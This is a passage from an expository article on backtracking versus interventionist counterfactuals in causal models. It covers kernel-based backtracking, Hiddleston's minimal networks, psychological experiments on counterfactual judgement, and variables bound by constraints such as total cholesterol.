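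$$A^* = U_A^* = 1 + \frac{2}{1+w}, \qquad C^* = A^* + 3 = 4 + \frac{2}{1+w}.$$

If all changes are penalized equally, $w = 1$, so $A$ would have been 2 and $C$ 5. If changing $U_A$ is penalized four times as heavily, $A$ would have been 1.4 and $C$ 4.4.

We could also ignore distance and give each alternative background its ordinary probability, so that $P_B(u^* \mid u) = P(u^*)$. This kernel discards everything we know about the actual case, so the answer is the same as if we had only learned that $B$ is 3 in an unknown case. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also allow kernels that combine distance with ordinary probability.

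### When backtracking agrees with an intervention

Now suppose only one background condition may change. If $U_A$ changes, $A$ must rise to 3 and $C$ would have been $3 + 3 + 0 = 6$. If $U_B$ changes, it must rise to 2, $A$ stays at 1, and $C$ would have been $1 + 3 + 0 = 4$, the same value that the intervention $do(B=3)$ gave.

The two answers match because $U_B$ appears only in the equation for $B$. Raising $U_B$ changes none of $B$'s other causes and affects $C$ only through $B$, so the rest of the model responds as it would if we replaced that equation. The match also requires that raising $U_B$ alone can bring $B$ to 3.

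The match can fail with the rewritten equation for $C$ from the discussion of modularity, $C := 2A + U_B + U_C$, because $U_B$ affects $C$ directly. Raising $U_B$ to 2 gives $C = 2 + 2 + 0 = 4$, but setting $B$ to 3 by intervention leaves $C$ at 2.

Backtracking gives 4 with either equation, or 5 with either if all changes count equally. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove more generally that if two models produce the same values from every background, they have the same backtracking counterfactuals for any given kernel. So we can't use these counterfactuals to tell whether $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X$, or a common cause determines both. Backtracking therefore requires less causal knowledge than predicting the result of an intervention, but it also provides less information about causes.

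### Hiddleston's minimal networks

Fisher (2016), in *Counterlegal dependence and causation's arrows*, describes Eric Hiddleston's 2005 account, which is based on which variables would have to change without a cause rather than on how much the background changes.

Take a causal network with its actual values, and consider other assignments of values that obey the same laws. A variable is a *causal break* if its value differs from the actual one although nothing has changed among the direct causes that made its actual value more likely. It is *intact* if it keeps its actual value and those causes are unchanged too. An alternative network is minimal for an antecedent when:

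- the antecedent is true in it;
- among the variables that are not effects of the antecedent, no other such network keeps all the same ones intact and more besides;
- no other such network has only some of its causal breaks.

A counterfactual is true if its consequent is true in every minimal network.

The account gives the right answer about Sue's bet on the coin, a case that was a problem for Lewis. If she had bet on tails, Joe would still have pressed the button, so nothing that favoured tails over heads would have changed. A different result would be a second causal break, so in the minimal network the coin still lands tails and Sue wins.

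In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, if we include the background conditions in the network, there are two minimal networks in which $B$ is 3. One changes only $U_B$ and gives $C = 4$, and the other changes only $U_A$ and gives $C = 6$. Changing both is not minimal, because it leaves fewer variables intact. So it is true that $C$ would have been either 4 or 6, but neither "$C$ would have been 4" nor "$C$ would have been 6" is true. This rules out 5, the answer that minimises the squared distance.

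Counting changes seems appropriate when the background conditions are separate events, such as a court's order. It is less appropriate for quantities, because a tiny change and an enormous one count the same. A kernel can favor either fewer changes or smaller ones, and von Kügelgen and colleagues compare Hiddleston's account to a kernel based on a particular kind of distance.

Hiddleston hoped one account would cover both backtracking and ordinary counterfactuals. Lee (2017), in *Hiddleston's Causal Modeling Semantics and the Distinction between Forward-Tracking and Backtracking Counterfactuals*, argues that some counterfactuals are ambiguous between the two. The firing squad example supports Lee, since the question is easy to read either way with the same model in mind.

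### Limiting what may change

A kernel that lets every background condition vary may produce too much backtracking. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit it, partly because they want computers to generate counterfactuals from data.

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, address the opposite problem, that interventions can be too unrealistic. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. An intervention in which Tom stands still while the bus brakes just as hard would defy the mechanics of falling. This matters in machine learning because, according to an earlier abstract of the paper, such a scenario may lie outside the training data, where a learned model's predictions are very unreliable. Their method therefore permits changes to earlier causes, but only as far as a criterion of naturalness requires.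 In the bus example, we might suppose that the bus braked more gently.

Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, apply backtracking to images. They train a neural network to stand in for each equation and assume that each equation is invertible, so that a variable and its direct causes determine its background condition. They then search for the nearest background that makes the antecedent true, or sample nearby ones. Using a set of handwritten digits where thicker strokes tend to be more intense, they ask what an image would have looked like if its intensity had been higher. The resulting digit is thicker as well as more intense, though they asked only about intensity.

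In their nearest background, any condition that cannot help to bring about the antecedent keeps its actual value, as $U_C$ did above. If we sample from a distribution instead, $U_C$ varies too. Suppose the kernel gives each background condition a normal distribution around its actual value, with a variance of 1. $C$ then has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1.5. Two thirds of that variance comes from $U_C$, which does not affect $B$.

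De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, remove this irrelevant variation by making the modeller choose a *scope*, which is the set of background conditions that may differ. Let $e$ stand for the actual values of the conditions in the scope and $\bar{e}$ for the actual values of the rest, so that $u = (e, \bar{e})$. For discrete variables, their kernel has the form

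$$P_B(u^* \mid u) = K(e^* \mid u)\,\mathbf{1}\{\bar{e}^* = \bar{e}\}.$$

The scope determines which conditions can change, and $K$ determines how likely each change is. Restricting the scope to $U_A$ and $U_B$ reduces the variance of $C$ from 1.5 to 0.5 and leaves its average at 5.

They use the equations for $A$, $B$ and $C$ with different observed values, $A = 1$, $B = 2$ and $C = 2$, and also suppose that $B$ had been 3. The table compares their case with the one above. Where both $U_A$ and $U_B$ may change, it gives the averages for equal variances.

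| What may change | Actual values 1, 1, 2 | Actual values 1, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The equation for $B$ (intervention) | $A=1$, $C=4$ | $A=1$, $C=3$ |
| Only $U_B$ | $A=1$, $C=4$ | $A=1$, $C=3$ |
| Only $U_A$ | $A=3$, $C=6$ | $A=2$, $C=4$ |
| $U_A$ and $U_B$ | $A=2$, $C=5$ | $A=1.5$, $C=3.5$ |
| Only $U_C$ | $B$ cannot be 3 | $B$ cannot be 3 |

A narrow scope may make the antecedent impossible, as the last row shows. An antecedent that is possible under one scope remains possible under a wider one, provided that the wider kernel still allows every change that the narrower one allowed, with the added conditions at their actual values. This rule does not apply when neither scope contains the other, as with $U_B$ alone and $U_C$ alone.

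Restricting the scope doesn't hold the other variables in the model fixed. De Aguas and Jullum fitted a causal model to a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They took people for whom a classifier predicted a lower income and asked what would have been different if it had predicted a higher one. Only the background condition for education could change, and the kernel drew its new value independently of the old one. Given a higher-income prediction, the average probability that the person had more education was 0.996. The average probability was also 0.766 for longer working hours and 0.633 for a different occupation, because education influences both in the model.

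### Antecedents that the laws rule out

Unlike an intervention, backtracking cannot always make its antecedent true. In the firing squad example, no background makes it true that the captain signalled and the first rifleman didn't shoot, so backtracking gives no answer to what would have happened in that case. The question is still sensible, and the answer seems to be that the second rifleman would have killed the prisoner.

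Fisher raises the same problem for Hiddleston. Suppose that physicists detect a photon. It seems true that if it had arrived earlier, it would have left earlier, since nothing travels faster than light. Backtracking gives this result, whereas Lewis's criteria seem to call for a small miracle that speeds up a single photon. But one of the physicists might say that if the photon had left when it did and still arrived earlier, their careers would have been made. No lawful network makes this antecedent true, so there is no minimal network in which a consequent could be false. On Hiddleston's account, it is therefore trivially true that their careers would have been made, and equally true that they would *not* have been.

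Fisher wants to remove as few laws as possible in such cases, but the result can depend on how we write the laws. Suppose a hydrogen bomb on an island would destroy two huts, and consider what would happen if it exploded and the first hut miraculously survived. If each hut has a separate law, we drop only the law for the first hut, and the second hut is still destroyed. If a single law covers both huts, dropping it leaves the fate of the second hut open. The two formulations are logically equivalent, so this is Goodman's difficulty again. Fisher concludes that we should change the laws in a way that follows the causal arrows.

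Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch another solution, which adds a switch $R_i$ to each equation:

$$V_i := \begin{cases} f_i(PA_i, U_i) & \text{if } R_i = \text{obs}, \\ R_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the switch is set to "obs" (for "observational"), the variable follows its ordinary equation. Otherwise it takes the switch's value. The kernel now covers the switches as well as the background conditions, so it can make some laws easier to break than others. We get pure backtracking if no switch may change, and Pearl's intervention if only the antecedent's switch may change and the background must stay the same.

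This makes every antecedent reachable if the kernel allows all the switches to move, but we must then decide how breaking an equation compares with changing the background, because the causal model doesn't specify this. In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, the nearest lawful background changes both $U_A$ and $U_B$ by 1, for a total distance of 2. If overriding the equation for $B$ adds a distance of less than 2, the nearest alternative is the intervention, and $C$ would have been 4. If it adds more than 2, $C$ would have been 5.

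### How actual and alternative backgrounds pair up

Even when the laws allow the antecedent, observational data don't determine the kernel. Suppose that a background condition takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and that a patient recovers if it is 2 or 3. One kernel maps 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Another maps 1 to 3, 3 to 2, and 2 to 1. Under both kernels, the three values are equally common among the actual backgrounds and among the alternative ones. But if a patient who had the value 1 and didn't recover had recovered, the value would have been 2 under the first kernel and 3 under the second. We can't use observations of patients to choose between the kernels, because we see each patient with only one background.

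If we prefer nearby backgrounds, we need a scale for measuring how near they are. Suppose that we measure $U_A$ in units half as large, so that its actual value is 2 and the equation for $A$ becomes $A := U_A/2$. Every observation and every intervention gives the same result as before. But any change in $A$ now requires twice as large a change in $U_A$, which makes the squared change four times as large. If we again measure distance by adding up the squared changes with equal weights, $C$ would have been 4.4 instead of 5. So the choice of distance needs a justification that doesn't depend on how the equations are written.

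De Aguas and Jullum show how much can depend on how actual and alternative values are paired. They ask how often the alternative education level was at least a bachelor's degree among people whose predicted income was low but would have been high. In 16 of their 18 combinations of scope, kernel and sex, the answer could be anything from 0 to 1 if we know only the separate distributions of actual and alternative values. If we also know how many people have both a low actual prediction and a high alternative one, the median width of the range falls to 0.122.

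They recommend justifying the kernel on scientific grounds or reporting results for several kernels. *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2023) likewise treats the choice of kernel as dependent on the application area. This advice is reasonable, but it means a backtracking answer depends partly on a judgement about which differences are plausible. Interventions avoid that judgement by keeping the whole background fixed.

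### Diagnosis and planning

Backtracking is useful for diagnosis, where we want to know what earlier differences would have led to a different result. If an engineer asks why $B$ was only 1 when it should have been 3, simply setting $B$ to 3 doesn't help. The engineer needs to know whether a higher $A$ or a higher $U_B$ would be the more plausible explanation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite the philosopher Julian Reiss, who argues that historians similarly backtrack because they want to know how an event could have come about, which a miracle wouldn't explain.

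For planning, we usually need an intervention. Someone who hopes to save the prisoner by jamming the first rifle should not reason that if the first rifleman didn't shoot, the court would have given no order. Jamming the rifle doesn't affect the court, so the second rifleman will still shoot. Similarly, von Kügelgen and colleagues consider a bank that tells an applicant to increase their income by $5,000 to get a loan. To predict whether this will work, the bank must account for how the extra income would affect the applicant's savings, but it should not assume that the applicant would also have had the kind of past that usually leads to such an income. Newcomb's problem is controversial because some philosophers do want to base their choice there on the backtracking answer.

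Sometimes a backtracking answer can also describe the result of an intervention. De Aguas and Jullum give two conditions that together guarantee this. One is that the changed background affects the outcome only through the variables we intervene on. In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, a change in $U_A$ affects $C$ partly by a route that bypasses $B$, so setting $B$ to 3 doesn't reproduce the effect on $C$, but setting $A$ to 3 does.

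The other condition is that the value a variable takes under backtracking must not carry hidden information about how the outcome will respond to that value. One of their abstract examples can be retold as a story about a drug that nobody takes but that would cure half of the patients. Under the alternative background, exactly those patients take the drug, so everyone who takes it recovers. But if a doctor gives the drug to patients without knowing which half they belong to, only half of them recover.

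Even when both conditions hold, the result may not be usable as advice. A plan can't depend on information that becomes available only after the outcome, and someone must be able to change the variables in it. In the income example, intervening on education, type of employer, working hours and occupation gives the same answer as backtracking, but the result is usable as advice only for a person who can change all four.

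## How people fill in the missing changes

Philosophers usually consult their own judgement about whether to backtrack in cases like the firing squad. Psychologists and linguists have asked other people similar questions, and the answers depend partly on how the experimenter asks them.

### Leaving the causes alone

In *Do We "Do"?* (2005), Steven Sloman and David Lagnado tested whether people keep an event's causes unchanged when they suppose that the event did not happen. In one scenario, which has the same structure as the firing squad, event A causes B and C, and B and C each cause D. Participants learned that D had occurred, then said whether D would still have occurred if B had not, and whether A would have occurred if B had not.

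Under an intervention on B, A and C stay the same, so the answer to both questions is "yes". Under Hiddleston's minimal networks, both answers are "no", because the laws allow B to be absent only if A is absent too. In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado report that 80% of participants answered "yes" about D and 79% about A. With concrete events instead of letters, the figures were 78% and 81%.

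Lance Rips found much more backtracking in *Two Causal Theories of Counterfactual Conditionals* (2010). In one of his devices, components A and B must both operate for C to operate, and C then makes D operate. Participants were told that all four were operating and asked whether A would have operated if C had not. *Backwards counterfactuals and the closest possible world*, by Grosu, Le and Ganea, reports that about half said "yes", which is the right answer if they were intervening on C. Under minimal networks the answer is "no", because either A or B could have stopped C from operating, so it isn't true that A would still have operated.

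Rips and Brian Edwards used the firing squad's structure again in 2013. When they asked what would have happened if B "had not operated", almost all participants said that the other components would not have operated either, at least when the causes always produced their effects and either B or C was enough for D. Participants backtracked less when they were asked what would have happened if B had "failed", and also when A only usually made B operate.

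These differences make sense if people are trying to explain B's absence. "Failed" suggests a fault inside B, which gives no reason to change A. An unreliable connection also allows B to be off while A is on, without breaking any law. A question can also mention an intervention explicitly. "If someone had jammed the first rifle" implies that the order was still given, whereas "if we had seen that the first rifleman didn't shoot" suggests that there was no order. Sloman and Lagnado's work indicates that people treat supposed interventions differently from supposed observations.

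### The order of the questions

Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that the two sets of experiments also differed in the order of the questions. Sloman and Lagnado always asked about the effect D before the cause A. Rips and Edwards let participants answer in any order, and most started with A.

Their first experiment repeated Rips and Edwards's procedure with 40 participants, who each answered 72 questions about eight devices. The average answers closely matched the earlier ones. One reliable device needed both B and C to make D operate. When asked what would have happened if B had not operated, 24 participants gave the full set of backtracking answers, and only 8 gave the answers that an intervention implies.

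In the second experiment, each of 320 participants saw one device and answered questions about its components in a fixed order, either A, C, D or D, C, A. The devices varied in whether D needed both B and C or only one of them, and in whether all or none of the components were operating at the start. Participants supposed that B had been in the opposite state.

| Order of questions | Participants | All answers fit minimal networks | All answers fit an intervention |
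|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 160 | 36 | 42 |
| D, C, A | 160 | 15 | 68 |

Asking about the cause first more than doubled the number of consistent backtrackers. But about half of the participants in each group gave answers that together fit neither theory. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people consider only part of the device at a time. Someone asked about D first may reason, without thinking about A, that C would have kept it going. When they are then asked about A, they are already supposing that B is off and C is on. They can explain this by saying either that A was on and B had a fault, or that A was off and C started by itself. Consistent with this, average answers about A were closer to the midpoint between "yes" and "no" than those about C or D.

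Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, reanalysed these data with a two-part model. The first part is a backtracking kernel, which gives each background condition some chance of keeping its actual value and otherwise draws a new value from its ordinary distribution. The second is *sequential commitment*, in which people sometimes treat their earlier answers as facts about the imagined situation when they answer the next question. They fitted four versions of the model to seven of the eight conditions at a time and measured the error on the one left out.

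| Average error (lower is better) | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| Intervention | 72.2 | 77.2 |

Random guessing gives 83.2. In the best version, people carry over an earlier answer about two thirds of the time. Adding commitment reduces the error more than adding backtracking does. These results therefore support backtracking less strongly than they support the idea that people build up one imagined situation across several questions.

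### Choosing between causes

Participants who said that A would not have operated in Rips's device with two joint causes might have imagined only A switched off, or both A and B. Grosu and colleagues therefore asked people to choose between pictures of two complete situations. They tested 46 adults and analysed the answers of the 36 who passed all the comprehension checks.

The participants learned about boxes that light up when someone puts coloured blocks on them. One box needed two blocks, another lit up with either of two blocks, and a third responded to only one of its two blocks. The box that needed two had both blocks on it and was lit. Participants then supposed that its light was off and chose between a picture with one block still in place and a picture with none. Minimal networks allow only the first picture, because removing both blocks changes more than is needed to turn the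 light off.

Participants chose the picture with fewer changes 96.3% of the time when the supposition was about a block, but only 56.5% of the time when it was about the light. For the light, the reported confidence intervals imply that 29 of the 36 participants chose that picture for the box with one working block, but only 15 did for the box that needed two blocks and 17 for the box where either block was enough. The last two results are no better than chance.

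Grosu and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to keep two possible causes in mind, or that they treat the two blocks as a unit. Both pictures obeyed the box's rule, so participants couldn't choose one with both blocks in place and the light off, which is what an intervention on the light would produce. The experiment therefore shows how people backtrack when they have to, but it doesn't measure how often they would choose to. It does count against Hiddleston's claim that people change as few causes as possible.

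### The two switches

People also seem to change more than necessary in a case without backtracking. *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals* (Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion, 2017) describes a light controlled by two switches, one at each end of a long hallway. The light is on when both switches are in the same position and off otherwise. At the moment both switches are up and the light is on.

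The researchers recruited participants online in the United States. Each participant saw a wiring diagram and judged one of five target sentences "true", "false" or "indeterminate". Each also judged a control sentence, "If switch A and switch B were both down, the light would be off", which is false. The researchers discarded 38% of the 2,299 responses, mostly because of wrong answers to the control sentence, which left 1,425.

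| If... | the light would be... | Participants | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch A was down | off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| switch B was down | off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| switch A or switch B was down | off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| switch A and switch B were not both up | off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| switch A and switch B were not both up | on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

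Most people accept that the light would be off if switch A or switch B was down, but few accept that it would be off if A and B were not both up. Yet the two if-clauses are true in the same situations, when at least one switch is down. This was supported by a pretest in which people saw a picture with both switches down. Of 145 people, 81% judged "switch A or switch B is down" true, and of 130 people, 91% judged "switch A and switch B are not both up" true.

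The difficulty of understanding "not both up" can't explain most of the original difference. When Ciardelli and colleagues changed the circuit so that the light was on only if both switches were up, 85% of 116 participants accepted that the light would be off if the switches were not both up. The original difference also remained when they replaced "down" with "not up", or "was" with "were".

The results are evidence against minimal change even if we ignore the sentence with "or". Suppose that the light is off in all the nearest worlds where A is down, and in all the nearest worlds where B is down. In any nearest world where the switches are not both up, at least one switch is down. If it is A, no world where A is down can be nearer, because the switches are not both up in those worlds either. So this is one of the nearest worlds where A is down, and the light is off. The same reasoning applies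 to B. If minimal change is right, then anyone who accepts the first two sentences in the table should also accept the fourth, no matter how they measure similarity.

Each participant judged only one target sentence, so the experiment didn't show any individual giving contradictory judgments. But if 66% of people accept the sentence about A and 65% accept the sentence about B, at least 31% must accept both, which is more than the 22% who accept the fourth sentence. The gap is probably much larger, because the switches play the same role and people who accept one sentence are likely to accept the other.

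A defender of Lewis could reply that the standard of similarity changes between sentences, and that "not both up" might lead people to count a world with both switches down as just as close to ours as a world with only one down. Lewis does let context affect similarity. But the defender would still have to explain why this antecedent changes the standard, since appealing to similarity alone doesn't explain it.

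### Foreground and background

Ciardelli and colleagues propose an explanation in which a supposition divides facts into a *foreground*, which may vary freely, and a *background*, which stays fixed. A supposition calls a fact into question if the fact helps to make the supposition false, or causally depends on a fact that does. Facts called into question are always in the foreground, and all others are in the background by default. This explanation doesn't compare worlds by closeness.

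More exactly, a fact $f$ contributes to the falsity of an assumption $a$ when there is some set $F$ of actual facts such that

$$F \text{ is consistent with } a, \text{ but } F \cup \{f\} \text{ is not}.$$

Let $a$ be "switch A is down". The fact that A is up contradicts $a$, and the fact that the light is on depends on A being up, so both facts are in the foreground. The fact that B is up stays in the background. With A down and B up, the circuit turns the light off.

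Now let $a$ be "A and B are not both up". The fact that B is up is consistent with $a$, but not once we add the fact that A is up, so A's position contributes to the falsity of $a$. By the same reasoning, so does B's. The state of the light depends on both positions, so nothing remains in the background, and we must consider all three ways the switches could fail to both be up. The light is off in two of them and on in the third, so neither "it would be off" nor "it would be on" is true.

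The rule also works for Goodman's match. The match's dryness doesn't help to make "the match was scratched" false, so the match stays dry. Its failure to light depends on its not having been scratched, so whether it lights may change.

About a third of participants answered "indeterminate" even when the antecedent mentioned only one switch. Ciardelli and colleagues suggest that these people kept nothing in the background and considered only the rules of the circuit. The effect of sentence order supports this. Of the people who judged "if switch A was down, the light would be off" before the control sentence, which supposes both switches down, 80% called it true, compared with 53% of those who judged it after. For "not both up... off", the figures were 20% before and 25% after. That sentence already puts both switches in the foreground, so there was no background fact left for the control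 sentence to affect.

### "Or" and Briggs's rule

The remaining sentence, with "or", has the same truth conditions as "not both up", but people give it different answers. Ciardelli and colleagues explain this using *inquisitive semantics*, a theory on which a sentence's meaning includes the alternatives it raises as well as its truth conditions. "A or B was down" raises two alternatives, which people consider as separate suppositions, while "not both up" raises only one. On this account, the conditional with "or" is true if the light would be off with A down and also off with B down, which explains why people give it about the same answers as the two simple sentences.

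Briggs had earlier extended causal models to antecedents with "or" by a slightly different rule. Halpern and Pass state it in a form equivalent to

$$(A \lor B) > C \;\leftrightarrow\; (A > C) \land (B > C) \land \big((A \land B) > C\big).$$

The rule implies that "if A or B, then C" always entails both "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", a principle called *simplification of disjunctive antecedents*. Halpern and Pass object that Briggs doesn't justify the rule and that Briggs admits most authors reject simplification. The example of Spain shows why most authors reject it. If Spain had fought for either the Axis or the Allies, it would have fought for the Axis. Simplification would then imply that if Spain had fought for the Allies, it would have fought for the Axis.

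The switches raise a separate problem for the last part of the rule. With both switches down, the light is on, so "if switch A or switch B was down, the light would be off" is false under Briggs's rule, but only 4% of participants called it false.

Simplification also causes trouble for inquisitive semantics. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, considers the claim that if Washington had rain or snow today, it would be likely but not certain to have rain. Simplification would imply that rain would be likely but not certain even if it were raining. The theory can avoid this by treating "rain or snow" as a single alternative. But then both kinds of weather are in the foreground, so we must consider some situations with only snow, and the theory gives no reason to favour rain.

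### Which intervention?

Lassiter thinks such examples reveal a general gap in theories based on interventions, since the antecedent often doesn't specify which intervention to make. Albert Einstein once said that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician. To evaluate this, we have to replace "physicist" with another occupation, but the antecedent leaves open whether he becomes a musician, a barber or an electrician. If the consequent had to hold for every replacement, Einstein would have been wrong.

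The foreground rule has the same difficulty when many facts jointly make an antecedent false. Suppose 90,000 people are at a concert and someone says that if not all of them had come, there would still have been a lot of people there. This seems true. But every person's attendance helps make "not all of them came" false, so the rule would require us to consider a situation in which nobody came.

Lassiter's remedy is to weight the possible interventions by how likely they are. Let $F^*$ be the facts that remain after we remove those the antecedent calls into question, and let $I_X$ be an intervention that makes the antecedent true by making $X$ true. Its weight is

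$$W(I_X) = \frac{P(X \mid F^*)}{\sum_{X'} P(X' \mid F^*)},$$

where the sum runs over all the ways of making the antecedent true. The probability of the counterfactual is the total weight of the interventions that make its consequent true. In the weather example, if rain has a probability of 0.02 and snow 0.001, "it would be raining" gets $0.02/0.021$, or about 0.95.

Consider also "if the riflemen had not both fired, the prisoner would still have died". Suppose that the colonel has a 1% chance of giving no order, and that each rifleman independently has a 10% chance of not firing when ordered. The probability that only the first fires is $0.99 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.0891$, and it is the same for the second. The probability that neither fires is $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0199$. So the counterfactual has a probability of

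$$\frac{0.0891 + 0.0891}{0.0891 + 0.0891 + 0.0199} \approx 0.90.$$

This calculation lets the colonel's order vary, as Lassiter intends. Yet the order neither contradicts the antecedent nor depends on whether the riflemen fired, so it should stay fixed under the foreground rule. With the order fixed, the answer is $0.18/0.19$, or about 0.95, and no longer depends on how likely the colonel was to give the order. So even with weights, we have to decide whether to backtrack.

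We know nothing about how anyone sets the switches, so Lassiter gives each one an even chance of being up or down. The three ways of not being both up are then equally likely, and "the light would be off" has a probability of two thirds. He suggests that this intermediate probability explains the many "indeterminate" answers. But the same calculation gives "the light would be on" a probability of one third, and participants accepted the two sentences about equally often. The foreground rule predicts this better, since it makes neither sentence true. Perhaps people report probabilities when the sentence contains "probably" and otherwise check whether the consequent holds in every case they consider.

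### From answers to meanings

Experiments like these are most useful for testing whether one sentence follows from others. The argument about the switches doesn't depend on any assumption about what makes worlds similar, so a defender of minimal change can't answer it just by choosing a better measure of similarity. But the test works only if the context stays the same from one sentence to the next, and the effect of the control sentence shows how easily context can change.

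The answers are weaker evidence of how people reach them. A participant who says that A would still have operated without B may have replaced B's equation and left everything else alone. In another interpretation, from Navarre and colleagues, people always backtrack but often stop at a cause that the experimenter didn't mention, such as a fault in the connection from A to B. Both processes lead to a "yes" to the question about A, so an experimenter who wanted to distinguish them would have to ask what had kept B from operating.

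The percentages also don't directly establish which answers are correct. Some participants misread the circuit. In the follow-up tests with "not up" and "were", the researchers rejected 72% and 67% of responses, respectively, mostly because participants answered the control sentence incorrectly. A majority can also be wrong, but what a sentence means depends on how speakers use it, so a theory that implies most competent speakers are wrong needs an independent explanation of their error.

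## Variables that cannot change alone

The total of a restaurant bill can't change while the items stay the same. A relation like this, which holds by definition or composition and that no intervention can break, is called a *constraint*. If we suppose that one variable in a constraint had been different, at least one of the others must change too, and the supposition may not determine which ones.

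### Twenty points of cholesterol

Doctors often report a patient's total cholesterol, which is mainly the sum of two kinds. LDL cholesterol helps build up plaque in the arteries, and HDL cholesterol helps clear it. Suppose a patient has an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 50, for a total of 170. What would the patient's risk of heart disease have been if total cholesterol had been 20 points higher?

The effect sizes in this example are invented. Let each extra point of LDL add 0.10 percentage points to the patient's risk, and let each extra point of HDL subtract 0.15. If the changes in LDL and HDL are $\Delta L$ and $\Delta H$, the change in risk is

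$$\Delta R = 0.10\,\Delta L - 0.15\,\Delta H.$$

The supposition only requires that $\Delta L + \Delta H = 20$. Substituting for $\Delta H$ gives $\Delta R = 0.25\,\Delta L - 3$, so the answer depends on how much of the rise is in LDL.

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | −10 | +20 | +4.5 |
| +20 | 0 | +20 | +2.0 |
| +12 | +8 | +20 | 0 |
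| +10 | +10 | +20 | −0.5 |
| 0 | +20 | +20 | −3.0 |

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines raised this problem in 2004, using cholesterol as their example. They called a manipulation *ambiguous* if different changes to the underlying variables could produce it.

A better experiment doesn't remove the ambiguity. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes a hypothetical trial in which diets keep total cholesterol high in one group of patients and at a medium level in another. The second group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. Even with no confounding and no random error, we can't infer the effect of total cholesterol from this result, because a different diet could have produced the same totals from different amounts of LDL and HDL. We also can't subtract the effect of LDL as a side effect, as we could with the attention that patients receive in a drug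 trial, because LDL is part of total cholesterol.

### Adding constraints to a causal model

Modellers usually avoid such problems with a rule like Gallow's, which keeps logically related variables out of the same model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that without this rule, a model could allow a meaningless intervention, such as making Martha say "hello" loudly without saying "hello".

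The rule causes a problem in medicine. LDL is hard to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from total cholesterol, HDL and another blood fat. A model that leaves out the total can't represent this estimate. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) therefore relax the rule by adding to a causal model a set of permitted combinations of values. A counterfactual is then true if its consequent holds in every permitted combination that satisfies the altered equations.

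Their cholesterol model includes a third kind of cholesterol, but two are enough to show how it works. With $D$ for diet,

$$LDL := f(D), \qquad HDL := g(D), \qquad TOT = LDL + HDL.$$

The last line has an ordinary equals sign because it is a constraint and has no causal direction. If we set LDL to 140, HDL stays at 50 and the constraint makes the total 190. But if we set the total to 190, the equations for LDL and HDL still give 120 and 50, which add up to 170. No permitted combination of values satisfies these equations when the total is 190, so every counterfactual with this antecedent is trivially true, including both "the patient would have had heart disease" and "the patient would not have had heart disease".

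Beckers and colleagues therefore need a new operation, $disc(X)$, which deletes the equation for $X$ without giving $X$ a value. The constraint can then determine $X$, at least in part. If we set the total to 190 and disconnect only LDL, HDL stays at 50 and LDL rises to 140. If we disconnect only HDL, it rises to 70. If we disconnect both, the two can take any values that add up to 190.

For variables with finitely many values, disconnecting a variable amounts to considering every value that it could have. Write $[Y \leftarrow y]\varphi$ for "if $Y$ were set to $y$, $\varphi$ would be true". Then

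$$[disc(X),\, Y \leftarrow y]\,\varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; \bigwedge_{x} [X \leftarrow x,\, Y \leftarrow y]\,\varphi,$$

where the large symbol means that the statement after it must hold for every value $x$. Values that violate the constraint make no difference, since they leave no permitted combination. With both kinds of cholesterol disconnected, it is therefore not true that the patient's risk would have been higher, and not true that it would have been lower.

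The same choice can arise when none of the variables is part of another. Beckers and colleagues describe a point on a plane by its horizontal and vertical positions, $X$ and $Y$, and also by its distance $R$ and direction $\theta$ from the origin. If the point is at $X = 3$ and $Y = 4$, then $R = 5$, and there are at least three ways to suppose that $X$ had been 4.

| Disconnected | Held fixed | Movement | New position |
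|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ and $\theta$ | Vertical position | Sideways | $(4, 4)$ |
| $Y$ and $R$ | Direction | Straight out from the origin | $(4, 5.33)$ |
| $Y$ and $\theta$ | Distance | Around the origin | $(4, 3)$ |

Other constraints leave no choice about what else changes. A temperature of 35°C is also 95°F. To suppose that the temperature had been 104°F instead, we must disconnect the Celsius variable, and the constraint then sets it to 40°C. A patient who would get heatstroke at 40°C would therefore have got heatstroke.

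With this notation we can state precisely what else changes, but we still have to choose which equations to disconnect. For total cholesterol, the causal model doesn't determine that choice, so Goodman's question about which truths to keep becomes a question about which equations to keep.

### An extra hour in the day

In the cholesterol example, we could at least ask about LDL and HDL separately. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, give a case where none of the variables can change alone. Let $W$, $E$, $S$ and $O$ be the hours that someone spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else in a day. Then

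$$W + E + S + O = 24.$$

Nobody can spend seven hours a day on each of four activities, because that would take 28 hours. An extra hour of work also leaves an hour less for something else, so we can't separate the effects of these two changes on health.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider whether a person's intention could determine which variable an intervention targets. If someone works less in order to exercise more, we might call this an intervention on exercise. But people don't always know their own motives, and it would be strange if the effect of exercise depended on those motives.

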